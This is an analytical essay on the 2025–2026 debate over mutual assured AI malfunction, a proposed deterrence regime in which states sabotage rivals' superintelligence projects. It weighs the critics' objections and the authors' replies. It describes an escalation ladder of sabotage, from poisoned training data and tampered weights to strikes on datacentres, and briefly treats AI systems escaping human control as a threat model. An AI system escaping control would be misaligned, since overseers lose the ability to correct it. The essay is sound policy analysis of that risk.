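# How the Authors of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction Answered Their Critics

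## The proposal and the exchange that followed

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed regime of deterrence between states competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that sought lasting dominance through superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it was complete. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the idea in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

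Security analysts and AI safety researchers objected mostly to MAIM and much less to the rest of the strategy. Hendrycks addressed some of their points in passing during the spring. The fullest answer, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), came in September 2025. Hendrycks wrote it with Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, and not with Schmidt and Wang, his co-authors on the original paper.

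### The three parts of the strategy

Deterrence, which concerns the other great powers, is one part of a larger plan. The other two parts have drawn little criticism. Nonproliferation aims to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, for instance by controlling where advanced chips go and guarding model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained AI model). Competitiveness covers what a state does to strengthen its economy and armed forces with AI, including making more of its own chips.

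Which part of the proposal applies depends on who holds a capability as well as how dangerous it is. In a Lawfare podcast interview with Hendrycks on 20 March 2025, Kevin Frazier supposed that a system superintelligent at either cyberattacks or biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM. Hendrycks answered that it would depend, since biological capability would be very risky in the hands of rogue actors but less interesting to a superpower.

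*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that great powers deter only "destabilizing" AI projects, and it warns of two possible outcomes from them. A state with sole control of a superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could effectively resist. Or the state might lose control of the system, which would harm its rivals as well. The paper's main example of a project that risks both is an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement. The paper distinguishes this from the AI-assisted research that companies already do.

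### Deterrence, denial and punishment

Deterrence means dissuading someone from an act by threatening to harm them if they do it. The deterring state sets a red line and threatens to respond if the other side crosses it. The threat works only if the other side believes that the deterring state can carry it out and is willing to bear the consequences, and only if the threatened harm outweighs what the other side hopes to gain. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), uses Taiwan as an example. The United States wants to deter a Chinese invasion, the implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack, and the threat includes military intervention and severe economic damage. Washington deliberately leaves its exact response vague, a policy called strategic ambiguity.

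Strategists distinguish two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial makes an aggressive act likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally to make it harder to invade. Deterrence by punishment threatens further harm, such as economic sanctions, that would leave the aggressor worse off even if the act succeeded.

Mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear condition from which MAIM takes its name, is the most extreme form of deterrence by punishment. Each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, because enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate. A first strike would therefore lead to the attacker's own destruction, and as long as both sides know this, neither has a reason to launch one.

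Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state that sees a rival closing in on superintelligence disables the project while it still can. The threat is therefore mainly to deny the rival superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja later described the nuclear parallel as a teaching device and compared MAIM instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But the original paper had set MAD and MAIM side by side, and several critics took the comparison at face value.

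### The escalation ladder and its upkeep

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term "maiming attack" for an act that disables or delays a rival's AI project. They arrange the options on an escalation ladder, an ordered set of responses from mild and hidden to severe and open:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and how far along it is.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers tamper with training data, model weights or chip production, so that the finished system performs worse than its developers expected.
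3. Overt cyberattacks. The attacker stops hiding and goes after, say, a datacenter's cooling system or the power plant that feeds it.
4. Kinetic attacks. The attacker uses physical force against datacenters, for example with missiles.
5. Broader hostilities. The conflict spreads to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

The steps matter because each one gives the target a chance to back down before the next. They also help the attacker, who may not know whether quiet sabotage will be enough and can find out by trying it. Abecassis points out that the highest step changes the threat from denial, which means damaging an AI project, to punishment, which means attacking something unrelated to AI and is more dangerous.

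The authors argue that no government needs to establish this regime because MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whose rivals can spy on and disrupt AI projects with relative ease. Beyond this descriptive claim, they argue that states should preserve the situation and make it more stable, and they recommend several measures for doing so.

Under the proposal, states should make the escalation ladder common knowledge. If each side knows which steps the other is ready to take, a government is less likely to mistake a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general war. States should also improve their ability to sabotage by cyberattack, so that leaders who feel they must act do not have to use missiles. Large datacenters should be built far from cities, as nuclear powers put missile silos in remote areas, so that a strike on one would not endanger a city's population.

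The remaining measures concern information. A state needs to tell a destabilizing project from a datacenter that only runs consumer services, and *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends against relying on spies alone. It suggests that the threat of a maiming attack gives states the leverage to demand transparency, including inspections. The tools it mentions include checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted datacenter inspections, though it describes AI-assisted inspections as mattering mostly in a more distant future, when development needs less concentrated computing power. Nonproliferation supports all of this, since a threat of sabotage does little to restrain a group that does not weigh consequences as governments do.

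In their summary of the same programme, Hendrycks and Khoja say that states should avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Some exposure is necessary, they argue, because states cannot deter a rival's project if they have no way to disrupt it. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar logic in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their defences against each other's missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja use the term "mutual vulnerability" for the corresponding condition in AI, in which each state's projects remain open to disruption by the other.

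### The critiques

RAND, an American research institute with a long history in nuclear strategy, published the earliest substantial critique on 13 March 2025. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that even a credible threat of sabotage would deter a state, since it would lose about as much by halting its own programme as by having it sabotaged.

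On 2 April, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They argued that AI development lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including an unmistakable red line and a response that is nearly certain to succeed. They wrote mainly about a case in which the United States leads and China makes the threats, although the original proposal covered rival states in general. They also focused largely on the descriptive claim, because they could not tell whether the original paper was a forecast or a recommendation.

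Abecassis published his critique on 11 April. He argued that sabotage would probably delay a rival without stopping it, and that fully automated research comes too late and is too hard to monitor to serve as the red line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could escape human control, published the essay in a series of single-author pieces that it says do not represent the views of the whole organisation. Abecassis opened by citing a precedent, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call in TIME for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky was writing about enforcing an agreement, whereas MAIM starts with the threat, which may or may not lead to one.

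On 14 August, Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, published the last of the four critiques relevant to the September reply. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argued that the United States and China cannot reliably observe each other's progress, so one might miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project.

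The four critiques are not fully independent. Wildeford and Delaney acknowledge that some of their points build on the RAND commentary, and Arnold refers readers to it for problems he does not cover. Abecassis drew his conditions for successful deterrence partly from *Understanding Deterrence*, an earlier work by Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND authors. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent critiques would be. A good answer to RAND would also partly answer the others.

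None of the three later critics rejects the whole paper. Abecassis grants that it describes the strategic situation correctly and that states will not let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. Wildeford and Delaney think many of its recommendations are worth adopting, especially on nonproliferation and competitiveness. Arnold believes that MAIM could work if states first fixed how they monitor one another. The critics dispute whether this particular threat would deter states, and what would follow if it did not.

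### The replies

Hendrycks's interview with Frazier took place a week after the RAND commentary and before the other three critiques, so it is better read as an explanation of the paper than as a reply. His first direct answer on red lines that can be dated even roughly is a post on X. Abecassis quotes it, so it must date from 11 April or earlier. Hendrycks gave "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a red line. He called this the most credible path to a superintelligence, and he expected the process to take months and to be visible enough for rivals to detect and disrupt.

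Two comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article also answer them. In one, a defender of the paper gives the same example in almost the same words and adds that red lines can evolve as governments talk. The commenter mentions official negotiations (Track I), unofficial meetings of experts (Track II) and confidence-building measures (small steps that reduce the risk of misunderstanding).

The other comment, also from a defender, concedes more. The commenter admits that the paper could have separated description from recommendation more clearly. In the commenter's account, the description is that states can currently watch and cripple any AI project that needs vast, centralised computing power, and have an incentive to do so when a rival threatens to pull far ahead. The recommendation is that states should work to keep this true even if AI development comes to need less centralised computing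 or moves behind heavier security. The commenter also agrees that limited visibility and doubts about whether an attack would work make MAIM less stable than MAD. These concessions are the commenter's own and can't be attributed to Hendrycks, Schmidt or Wang.

Hendrycks and Khoja's essay of 22 September 2025 is the only one of these replies to address all four critiques by name. In it, they argue that the danger of conflict comes from the race to superintelligence itself, that their proposals would reduce that danger, and that deterrence can work without precise red lines. In a note on the cross-posted version, Khoja wrote that the essay perhaps made the case for AI deterrence better than the original paper had. It is therefore the right text for judging the defence, but any change of position in it should be attributed only to Hendrycks and Khoja.

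The September essay appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine. Hendrycks is its editor-in-chief, and the Center for AI Safety, which he founded and directs, funds it. He and Khoja disclose both facts at the foot of the essay. The magazine had published Arnold's critique less than six weeks before, so its editors did give space to an opponent. The essay still calls for some caution, because Hendrycks was defending his own proposal in his own magazine, and its arguments lack the support that an independent editor or referee might have given them.

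### The debate in 2026

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* recast the argument for MAIM as three claims that lead to two conclusions and examined the grounds for each. Other critics meanwhile turned to alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposed mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. His former co-author Karl Mueller returned to the subject in April with *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which described a strategy that relies on making a country's AI sector more resilient.

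On the other side, Khoja wrote about deterrence again in August 2026, this time with Felix Choussat, a visiting policy researcher at the Center for AI Safety. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read, but not alter, internal communications, work logs, code and records of computer use. Choussat and Khoja believe this access would let the inspectors enforce a ban on autonomous AI research. They thank Hendrycks for suggesting the premise.

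The 2025 paper relied on the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept inspection. Choussat and Khoja expect much of that persuasion to come from fear of unemployment, terrorism and runaway AI systems, and they turn to sabotage only if it fails. If either country refused inspection or later stopped allowing it, they write, the other could still slow its AI development through deterrence, using export controls, sabotage of key suppliers, poisoned training data or attacks on chips modelled on Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

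## The authors' case for deterrence

Hendrycks and Khoja start with what states would want to do, then turn to what states should do. They argue that sole control of a superintelligence could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, and that its rivals could not rely on its promise to hold back. A lead of a few months might be enough, because an intelligence recursion could progress far faster than human researchers or escape anyone's control. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to disrupt such a project, whether or not their governments know of MAIM. The remaining choice is between disruption with no agreed pattern and disruption that follows steps both sides already understand.

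### Dominance and distrust

Hendrycks and Khoja list several "superweapons" that a superintelligence might design, including missile defences, new kinds of drone and highly destructive cyberweapons, but they put more weight on speed. A state whose AI scientists far outperformed everyone else's could field new weapons before its rivals had learned to counter the previous ones. Weaker states can tolerate ordinary military inequality partly because they can fall back on nuclear weapons, so the argument is strongest if superintelligence threatens that protection too.

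Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list ways analysts think this could happen. A state might use AI to find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even a superintelligence would struggle against the available countermeasures. Delaney is also doubtful, because a government can block the obvious cyberattack by isolating its nuclear command systems from outside networks. More speculative schemes, such as swarms of tiny drones that jam missile launchers with small explosions, would probably miss part of the arsenal, and dozens of warheads might survive.

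The argument can withstand much of this doubt, because a rival acts on what it fears. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified worries about a disarming strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. But the doubts still weaken the motive for sabotage, because a government that trusts its surviving warheads to deter an attack has less reason to run the risks. Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to almost wholly disempower it. This is a personal estimate, but Delaney made it after reading both the critiques and the September reply.

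The claim about distrust is the strongest part of the case. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a state makes a promise while it is still vulnerable, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is dominant. Delaney suggests that the United States could address this by writing two rules for its models. They must not help overthrow foreign governments, and they must block any attempt to build a successor without the same safeguard. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such tight limits.

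He also distinguishes being able to defeat a rival from being able to do so without heavy losses. A state could be nearly certain of winning and still decide against subduing China because of the lost trade, the diverted resources and the danger to its own cities. A dominant United States might therefore leave China alone, but China couldn't count on that, and Hendrycks and Khoja's argument depends only on this uncertainty.

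### How a small lead could become a large one

Wildeford and Delaney dispute an earlier step in the argument. Superintelligence brings dominance only if the state that has it is far ahead of everyone else, and they see several reasons to expect a small gap. The United States kept its lead in AI between 2022 and 2025, but progress came at a manageable pace and China stayed only about six months behind. China could probably steal the models it failed to build, and its nuclear forces would probably survive in any case.

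In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja point to intelligence recursion. A state that fully automated AI research might scale up its research so sharply that it reached superintelligence while its rivals were still working at human speed. A commenter defending the original paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article had already made this point more usefully, writing that the gap in capability between a state and its rival is the danger, and that a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability when progress accelerates.

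Suppose the leader's capability at time *t* is *f(t)*, and the follower takes the same path *d* months later, so its capability is *f(t − d)*. The gap is *f(t) − f(t − d)*, which for a short delay is roughly *d* times the current rate of progress. If the rate rises tenfold and the delay stays the same, the gap grows about tenfold. Sam Altman of OpenAI, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, has raised the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year, or even in a month. At a decade a year, a six-month lead equals five years of research at the old pace. At a decade a month, it equals sixty. These figures assume that the higher speed lasts for the full six months and that more research brings proportionally more capability. Nobody knows whether either assumption is true.

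The reply therefore shows that being "six months behind" does not imply being "not far behind". Wildeford and Delaney's evidence comes from years when people did most of the research, so it is weak evidence about a period when they do not. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle are arguably already visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers, but that its later course is very hard to predict.

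But by the same algebra, the lead could fail to matter. If progress slows as the leader runs into limits, the gap shrinks again and the follower reaches the same level *d* months later. The leader has to do something lasting before then. Delaney suggests that it might interfere with its rivals' AI development while it builds up an economic and then a military advantage. Mazarr, writing after the September reply, thinks the leader would not have enough time for this. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach different fields at different times, and he points out that someone must still validate scientific discoveries and manufacture the products, which may take years. An article in Lawfare adds that weapons were already spreading quickly between states before the digital era, and that AI should spread even faster because it is easier to copy.

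Mazarr's objection is strong if dominance depends on factories but weaker if it depends on software. A leader that could disable its rival's datacentres by cyberattack would not need years of production to keep the rival behind. The dispute over the gap therefore depends on whether the leader could block the follower's progress within the time it had, and neither side offers much evidence on that.

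Hendrycks and Khoja support their case mainly with the plans of AI companies. Besides Altman, they quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic on how a temporary lead could become a durable one. Both men run companies that benefit when people believe this. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states cannot stake their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. That is a fair argument for watching a rival's laboratories closely and preparing to act, but a weaker one for a missile strike, because a cautious government must also weigh the chance of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney similarly argue that states would need to be very confident of the danger before they reacted with hostility.

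Model theft raises a separate difficulty. If China can copy the best American model whenever it likes, it need not fear that the United States will have sole control. The same commenter replied that stealing weights is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. This stretches the term too far, since the thief gains a copy but leaves the rival's project undamaged. If every act that keeps rivals close counted as maiming, MAIM would seem to be working even in a race without sabotage.

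The option of stealing a rival's models does affect a state's motive for sabotage, and the two sides are closer on this than they seem. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state such as Russia might turn to preventive war if it lost hope both of disrupting its rivals' projects and of stealing their best models, which implies that theft can ease some of the pressure to attack. This effect may not last, because a stolen model would go out of date quickly during a recursion. Delaney also notes that China might lack the computing power to compete even with identical models. But better security for model weights, which the original paper recommends as protection against terrorists, would also close off theft as an option for rival states.

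Rivals have a motive for deterrence even if neither is ahead, because a recursion might produce a system that obeys no government. Hendrycks and Khoja infer that even allies of the racing state would have reason for grave concern. This is the better argument against a critic who expects the United States and China to stay level, since two states running recursions side by side double the number of chances for an accident. However, a state that believed in the danger would have reason to hold back without any threat from abroad, so a threat matters most against a government that thinks the danger is small or manageable.

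Hendrycks and Khoja conclude from these motives that states face a "default regime of unstructured preemption", which an understood escalation ladder and agreed inspections could make more stable. This conclusion depends on their claim about the default. If governments would otherwise leave each other's laboratories alone, a published threat of sabotage would create a danger where there was none. Delaney puts the chance that sabotage or the threat of it will slow American development by six months or more at about 25%. He multiplies 70% for the fear of disempowerment by 60% for Chinese sabotage and 60% for American acquiescence. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument doesn't require sabotage to succeed, since failed attempts could also be dangerous. Still, a 25% chance falls far short of showing that MAIM already describes relations between the great powers. Mazarr proposes a structure without threats,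 in which the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's progress.

### Self-defence and the law on force

The RAND commentators had called the threat to sabotage a rival's AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the commentators mistake self-defence for aggression. They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while its rivals are trying to keep some balance of power. They also claim that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that threatening sabotage can be a proportionate and justified response.

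Sabotage can be self-defence and still be coercive. To coerce a state is to change its behaviour by threatening it, and a state can do that in its own defence, as every nuclear power does. The RAND phrase therefore doesn't show that sabotage is wrong. Whether it is justified depends on whether building a superintelligence gives other states a right to use force.

The term "act of war" has little role in the modern law on this question. The United Nations Charter of 1945 uses the terms "force" and "armed attack" instead. Article 2(4) requires states to refrain from the threat or use of force against one another's territorial integrity or political independence, and Article 51 preserves their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, Article 51 allows self-defence only once an attack occurs, but many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also act against an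 attack that is about to happen.

They rely on the *Caroline* affair for this exception. In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer carrying supplies to Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later insisted that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its force had stayed within what that necessity required.

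Lawyers and strategists distinguish pre-emptive force, which is used to stop an imminent attack, from preventive force, which is used to remove a danger that may develop later. The legality of pre-emption is contested, and prevention has very little support in international law. When Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

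The original paper describes the regime as one of "preventive sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja instead write of "preemption", which is also their word for American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. They reserve "preventive war" for what a desperate state might start if nobody stabilised the situation. Preemption has a better legal status than prevention, but they do not show that the facts have changed. The legal difference depends on how close an attack is, and a strike on an unfinished AI project is preventive however small the strike. The Iranian comparison has the same problem. Many international lawyers judged the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 unlawful because no Iranian attack was imminent.

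Hendrycks and Khoja describe a rival's superintelligence as an imminent threat, but only the rival's possession of it would be imminent. An attack would require a further decision, which the rival might never make. States have long lived beside enemies with weapons able to destroy them, without treating possession of those weapons as an armed attack.

They could have made a better legal argument. When judging whether a threat is imminent, some governments and lawyers ask whether the victim will have a later chance to defend itself. If a superintelligence could disable a nuclear arsenal, the weeks before its completion might be the last chance, whereas Webster's test suits a world in which a state can usually still hit back after an attack. The argument would still need evidence that the rival meant to attack, and a spy in a datacentre is unlikely to find any. It is also open to too many states,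 since a government losing its own race for dominance could use it as easily as one that had held back.

The argument from loss of control fits self-defence even less well, because an accident has no attacker. International law recognises a plea of necessity for a state facing grave and imminent peril, but on the usual view that plea cannot excuse an unlawful use of force.

MAIM works through threats, so the legal difficulty arises before anyone attacks a datacentre. The International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a state may not threaten force that it would be unlawful to use. A nuclear power can answer that it threatens force only in response to an attack, but a state that threatens to bomb a rival's datacentre over a research project cannot. The lower steps of the escalation ladder are easier to defend, because international law contains no general ban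 on espionage and governments disagree about when a cyberattack amounts to force. Hendrycks and Khoja claim self-defence for sabotage as a whole and do not separate these steps.

So the reply does not resolve the legal difficulty, and it does not discuss the Charter or the *Caroline* test. Its claim is more plausible as a prediction. A government that believed a rival was weeks away from permanent dominance might well treat the project as an act of war, whatever its lawyers advised. But the target would probably regard the sabotage as the unlawful act and feel entitled to respond.

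### Whether norms will adapt

Hendrycks and Khoja admit that few people now see building a superintelligence as a grave escalation. Wildeford and Delaney had argued that training an AI system is seen as normal and legitimate, that firing missiles at datacentres is seen as unacceptable, and that MAIM requires governments to reverse those attitudes. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September that norms follow strategic realities. They say mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They argue that once security officials grasp what superintelligence could do, states will have little trouble justifying their efforts to disrupt it, both abroad and at home.

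Delaney repeats the comparison as a point in MAIM's favour and notes that cyberattacks are already normal, so only the more violent steps would require new attitudes. He still thinks a government may find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin.

The comparison shows that a strategic doctrine can go from unthinkable to orthodox within a lifetime, but it is less helpful about timing. In 1930 nobody had discovered nuclear fission. Attitudes changed after the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs in 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and American officials adopted the language of assured destruction only in the 1960s. Governments saw the evidence first and then had about two decades to absorb it. MAIM requires them to change their minds before a superintelligence exists, because once it does, its owner might be beyond deterrence. Rendall and colleagues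 expect policymakers to dismiss the technology as science fiction as long as it remains theoretical. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. But they think clear signs that the rival's AI systems were in the middle of an intelligence explosion could lead a government to accept the risk of nuclear war, as Washington did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Norms might therefore shift quickly, but perhaps only in the last months before superintelligence, when there would be little time to agree on limits.

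The nuclear precedent is also awkward for the paper's argument, because the norm that took hold was retaliation. The closest Cold War equivalent of a maiming attack would have been a strike on a rival's nuclear weapons programme before it produced a bomb. American officials discussed such strikes against the Soviet Union and later China, but their presidents decided against them.

Nonproliferation is a better parallel for Hendrycks and Khoja than 1930. Wildeford and Delaney remark in a footnote that for states outside the five official nuclear powers, building a nuclear weapon is itself the red line. This norm treats developing a weapon as grounds for a response, and it took hold within about a generation of Hiroshima. However, it rests on a treaty under which most states renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspection. Governments have used force in its name against weaker countries such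 as Iraq and Iran, but never against a nuclear-armed great power. The United States and China would have to accept a similar norm between themselves, and in the simplest forms of MAIM that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, no new treaty would establish it.

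## The critics' case that the threat would not deter

The critics' central objection is that a state could know about the threat of sabotage, believe it and race anyway, even if governments came to accept sabotage as a legitimate response to a bid for dominance. Wildeford and Delaney reach this conclusion by comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence, Abecassis by starting from general conditions for successful deterrence, and Rehman and colleagues by comparing what a state loses by stopping with what it loses to sabotage.

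### The seven features of nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that, in their view, make MAD work. They then look for each feature in MAIM, and find four missing and three uncertain:

| Feature | Under MAD | Under MAIM, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A missile launch is unmistakable | Missing: AI progress is gradual, so no single step clearly calls for a response |
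| Clear visibility | A state sees the missiles in time to react | Missing: a rival could hide a project, and outsiders could misjudge what its AI can do |
| Clear attribution | The victim knows whom to strike | Missing: an attack run by AI could imitate another country's methods or have no clear operator |
| Retaliation survives a first strike | Enough weapons remain to strike back | Uncertain: nobody knows whether future AI attacks could break a state's defences |
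| Retaliation succeeds | The attacker cannot intercept it | Uncertain: sabotage may fail, and the target may rebuild or move its training elsewhere |
| Weapons stay under control | Warheads are inert until someone launches them | Uncertain: an advanced AI system might escape human control |
| Mutual understanding | Each side knows all of the above | Missing: governments do not yet operate on these principles |

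Hendrycks and Khoja object that this list judges MAIM by the standards of retaliatory deterrence. A state that disrupts a project before any attack does not need weapons that can survive a first strike. They also argue that nobody needs to know who carried out the sabotage, because a developer who expects it has a reason to hold back no matter who is responsible.

Arnold, though a critic, makes the same distinction between MAIM and MAD in his AI Frontiers article. One defender who commented under Wildeford and Delaney's article pointed out that its entries on attribution and on surviving a first strike describe attacks by AI systems, whereas MAIM is about attacks on AI projects. A missile strike on a datacentre is easy to attribute, and a state whose own project has been sabotaged can normally still sabotage its rival's.

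This reply answers the objections about attribution and about retaliation surviving a first strike, at least as Wildeford and Delaney describe them. Their objections about the other five features still apply, though they don't all count equally against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney raise their doubts about sabotage under the heading of successful retaliation, but the doubts apply just as well to a threat of denial, whose strength depends on how likely the sabotage is to work. Clear red lines and visibility matter even more without retaliation, because a state that wants to disrupt an unfinished project has to judge how close the project is to completion, whereas a nuclear power can wait until missiles are in the air.

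Mutual understanding is easier to establish. Governments lacked it in 2025, but they could fix that by telling one another which projects they would attack, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, so its absence was not a flaw in the design. The risk of losing control of an AI is a reason to stop a rival's project, but it has little to do with whether the threat deters.

Attribution also matters because Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line and that worse will follow. Developers can't learn this from a training run that fails for no apparent reason. They may blame their own engineers, and even if they suspect sabotage, they have to guess which country did it and what it wants them to stop. The saboteur could privately admit responsibility, but it would then lose the protection of secrecy. Anonymous sabotage can therefore delay a project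 but is hard to use for bargaining.

Mazarr points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks could prevent the attack. A nuclear power with submarines at sea faces no such deadline, because it can retaliate after being struck. Mazarr concludes that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, which rested on each side's secure second strike, its assured ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja cannot easily reject this contrast, because their answer to Wildeford and Delaney depends on it. By describing MAIM as preemption, they escape the requirements of retaliation but also give up its main advantage, which is that an uncertain government can wait.

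Their more general defence against comparisons with MAD is that it has worked even though the world has often strained its assumptions of rational leaders, secure second strikes and overwhelming arsenals. They also set MAIM a more modest goal. MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for generations, while MAIM has to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a verifiable regime.

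The shorter period matters, but it includes the years when the threat may be weakest. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses game theory to model two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches humans across most tasks. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. In each later round until AGI arrives, it chooses whether to comply with an arrangement of mutual restraint, race openly or cheat in secret. As the states come to believe that AGI is near, there is less time left to punish a cheat, so the prospect of punishment deters them less. Only penalties that would still apply after AGI arrived might continue to deter. A transition to a verified regime would therefore have to come early.

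### Abecassis's seven conditions

Abecassis does not rely on the nuclear comparison, so the reply about retaliation and attribution leaves his argument untouched. He sets seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The other side believes that it is able to carry out the threat.
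5. The other side believes that it is willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other side stands to gain.
7. The other side is responsive enough to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks the conditions about red lines are MAIM's greatest weakness. This criticism depends on how well states can observe one another's AI research. He also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. He is less doubtful that a state could convince a rival it is willing to attack. Open attacks are so risky that the rival may not expect them, but a state can show its determination by climbing an escalation ladder one step at a time until the rival takes it seriously.

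Abecassis argues that a state will put up with a great deal to keep developing superintelligence if it expects lasting dominance from success and fears subjugation if a rival gets there first. Strategists often prefer denial to punishment because denial is less likely to cause escalation, but denial deters only if it comes close to guaranteeing failure. Abecassis infers that a state that can only delay its rival would have to turn to punishment, and MAIM would then lose much of the stability that made denial attractive.

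Abecassis offers some evidence from two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which the players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly. Both sides slowed down but continued. He acknowledges that this is a small sample. The players also had no real cities or careers at risk, so they may have been bolder than governments would be.

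MAIM has its best chance with the seventh condition on Abecassis's list. He notes that leaders are often averse to risk, so they might give up a project that would probably fail even if its expected value favoured going ahead. The near-certain loss of a vast investment could be enough to deter them. But fear of a rival can make leaders reckless. And because private companies do most of the AI development, the race continues unless governments step in, and a government that does may worry that it is giving up its chance of winning.

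Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, similarly argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) that if states agree that a future AI capability will bring an enormous advantage, there may be no effective way to deter them from developing it. She expects threats to work better against particular military uses of AI. But she allows that MAIM might have some effect, because a state that could credibly threaten the power supplies, chips and facilities that AI depends on might still influence a rival's calculations.

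Lonergan also includes a requirement that Abecassis does not list separately. Drawing on Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work shaped nuclear strategy, she argues that a threat has to come with reassurance, so that the other side believes it will escape punishment if it complies. Under MAIM, a compliant state would leave its datacentres exposed and would have to trust its rival not to attack them anyway. If it expected sabotage whatever it did, it would gain nothing by holding back. An escalation ladder that both sides understand could help, provided it also makes clear which projects are safe from attack.

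### Whether stopping costs as much as sabotage

Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged. This objection holds even if the threat is entirely credible. The state may as well continue and hope to escape sabotage, just as someone told to tear up their lottery ticket or have it torn up for them may as well keep it.

A few invented numbers show how strong this objection is. They come from none of the participants in the debate, and only their proportions matter. Let *W* be what success is worth to the racing state and *L* the cost of losing its programme. Sabotage succeeds with probability *p*, and when it does, the rival adds a further punishment *E*, such as an attack on assets unrelated to AI. A state that races can expect

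(1 − *p*)*W* − *p*(*L* + *E*)

while a state that stops gets −*L*, on the assumption that stopping costs it the whole programme. Racing is therefore unattractive only if

*E* > (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*) / *p*

If the rival threatens only the programme, *E* is zero, and the condition fails for any value of *p* below 1. This is the algebraic form of Rehman and colleagues' objection that a state does better by racing unless sabotage is certain to succeed. With *W* = 100 and *L* = 10, *E* must exceed about 12 if sabotage works nine times in ten, which is slightly more than the programme is worth. If sabotage works half the time, *E* must exceed 110, which is more than the prize. It follows, as Abecassis infers, that a state with unreliable sabotage has to threaten something catastrophic.

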